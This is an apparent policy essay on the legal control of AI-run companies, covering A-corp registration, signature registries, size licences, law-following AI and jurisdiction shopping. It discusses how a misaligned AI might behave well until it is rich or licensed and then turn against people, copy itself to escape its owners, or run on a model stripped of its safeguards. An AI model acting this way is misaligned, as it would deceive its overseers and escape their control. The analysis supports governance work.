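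Under the proposal, AIs would do such work through a registered company with identified human owners. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which relies on a secret key and lets the manager sign documents in a way nobody else can forge. Anything the manager signed would legally count as the company's act, and the company could not later claim that the AI had exceeded its authority. Owners would normally have limited liability, though courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

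The manager could give other AIs limited permissions. For example, one could be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Every action would carry a signature, so investigators could trace the permissions back to the company and its owners.

A public registry would let outsiders check these signatures in a fraction of a second, much as web browsers confirm that a site is genuine. It could also list each AI's limits, such as a maximum contract value of $10,000 or a ban on trading in a certain market. A deal outside those limits would fail.

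Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are. AI agents would have to show their credentials when they did business, and the businesses they dealt with would have to check them, as banks check the identity of new customers. A business that failed to check could share the liability for any harm. A narrower version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

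The argument for these rules is that governments cannot tax or regulate what they cannot identify. Arbel and colleagues compare the A-corp to the surnames that Spanish officials assigned in the Philippines so that clerks could keep track of people. A tax office would know what each A-corp owned and whom to pursue for its debts. The duty to verify is the most practical part of the design because officials would not have to search for every unregistered AI. An agent that needed credentials to open a bank account or rent computing power would have a strong reason to get them. It could still avoid the system by hiring a human to place its orders, or by operating through an ordinary company whose director signed whatever it proposed.

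A more serious worry is that A-corps would give money and legal rights to misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what people want. Such an AI might behave well for years and turn against people once it was rich enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that it would seek resources anyway, and that without an A-corp it would do so less visibly. Courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets, and an AI that could pursue its goals lawfully would gain less from rebelling. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop an AI that rebelled. An AI that copied itself to escape its owners would also struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

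These replies are convincing about an AI that misbehaves while it is still weak, but less so about one that waits. The registry would record a company's actions but not its manager's goals, so an AI that waited would have a clean record. Confiscation would have to happen before the company was strong enough to resist it. Other A-corps might not help if they ran on the same model and had the same goals.

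Arbel and colleagues would let an A-corp own property, make contracts and go to court, but would leave its other powers, including political spending, to policymakers. A legislature could use the registry to withhold permission for election spending, but in the United States the owners would probably sue, relying on *Citizens United*. Even without a ban, the registry could show officials that 50 donors had the same owner, which they need to know to enforce a cap on donations. Voters might learn less, because an A-corp's credentials would not have to reveal its owner's name to the businesses it dealt with. A separate rule would be needed to require that name on its political advertisements.

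### Limits on size and licences to grow

Arbel and colleagues also mention licences that would tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, and banking offers a precedent. In 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the about $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in June 2025, after judging that the bank had improved its controls. A regulator can evidently hold a very large company to a size limit for years, but banks have to report their assets regularly, and examiners work closely with the largest ones.

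An automated firm could try to avoid a limit on its assets by splitting. If no company could own more than $1 billion, someone with $50 billion could form 50 companies. The regulator would have to add up the assets of companies under the same control, which is much easier with a reliable register of owners. It might also want to group companies that run on the same AI model, since they may act alike whoever owns them. But that would treat thousands of unrelated shops as one firm because they had bought the same software.

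A company's good record is also poor evidence of how a newly installed AI manager will behave. Developers release new models every few months, and a firm that replaced a careful model with a reckless one would keep its licence unless the change led to a new review. Frequent reviews would cost small firms proportionally more than large ones. An AI that understood the scheme would also have a strong incentive to behave well until it had permission to grow.

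### AI agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. They prioritize high-stakes uses, such as government work, and the most important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law. They think developers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined doing, because current models can read statutes and reason about them.

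AI agents that refuse illegal orders could replace the check that employees provide in a company when they refuse such orders. Governments could buy only agents that had passed tests of obedience to the law, or require developers to test every model before selling it. Many current models would fail, judging by the uneven compliance that Okamoto and colleagues found. Owners could also look for a model without the restriction. Arbel and colleagues point to a public version of an OpenAI model from which outsiders have removed most of the safeguards.

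Even perfect obedience to the law would not rule out political domination, because most corporate influence is legal. A law-following AI would not bribe a senator or disguise a donation, but it could give millions to a super PAC and file expert comments on a thousand obscure regulations. It could also lobby to weaken a law and then comply with the weaker version.

### Firms that move to the most permissive state

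LoPucki argues that strict company laws fail because companies can leave. A company can sell its assets to a new company in another state, merge with one there or, in many places, convert into one, all without moving its offices or machines. States earn money from registrations, so they have reason to offer light rules, and one permissive state is enough to let companies avoid strict laws elsewhere. LoPucki thought preventing or controlling algorithmic entities would take four changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and international tracing of money in real time. Competition for registrations would make these changes hard to achieve before it was too late.

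Europe has had a similar problem. Some countries followed a "real seat" rule, under which a business with its head office in the country had to register there or lose its status as a company. In the *Centros* case of 1999, a British company that did no business in Britain wanted to operate only in Denmark. Its owners had avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement by registering in Britain, but the EU's highest court held that Denmark still had to register the company's branch.

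States can set rules for companies that operate within their borders, wherever those companies are registered. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize assets in its territory and set conditions for doing business there. Andon Market would have to obey California's wage and safety laws even if its owners had registered it in Delaware. California could also require any company that rents a shop or hires staff there to name a human who can stop its AI. Some states already apply rules to outside companies, but LoPucki expected little from them because they mostly cover relations among shareholders and directors, which hardly matter in a firm run by an algorithm. A rule about who may control the firm would avoid that weakness, but it would still have to comply with legal protections for trade between US states or, in the EU, for companies' right to operate in other member countries.

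Local rules are weakest against a company with no presence in the country. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building an illegal database of faces. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the rest of the EU and called the decision unenforceable. An automated firm trying to influence a country's politics would usually need at least a local broadcaster to show its advertisements or a local lobbyist to meet legislators. A duty to verify would fall on them, and the government can easily find them.

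The global minimum tax shows that governments can also make permissive rules less rewarding. It applies to multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million a year. If one of them earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it pays €5 million there, and its home country can collect roughly another €10 million to bring the rate up to 15 percent. If the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can. The low rate no longer saves the company money, so the low-tax country has a reason to collect the €10 million itself. Ireland raised its rate for large multinationals from 12.5 to 15 percent in 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent in 2025.

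Governments could refuse to recognise limited liability for AI-run companies registered in places that do not identify owners, much as the real seat rule did for companies registered outside the country where they were run. Human owners would then gain little from registering in such places. Losing limited liability would not affect a firm with no owners, but such a firm would be harmed if courts refused to let it own property or enforce its contracts.

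One powerful country can weaken such an arrangement. After the United States threatened retaliatory taxes on foreign investors, American multinationals won an exemption from the tax's main cross-border rules. They still owe the minimum taxes that individual countries charge on profits earned within their borders. If the largest automated firms are also American, other countries will probably find it easier to keep rules on what those firms do locally than rules on how they are run in the United States.
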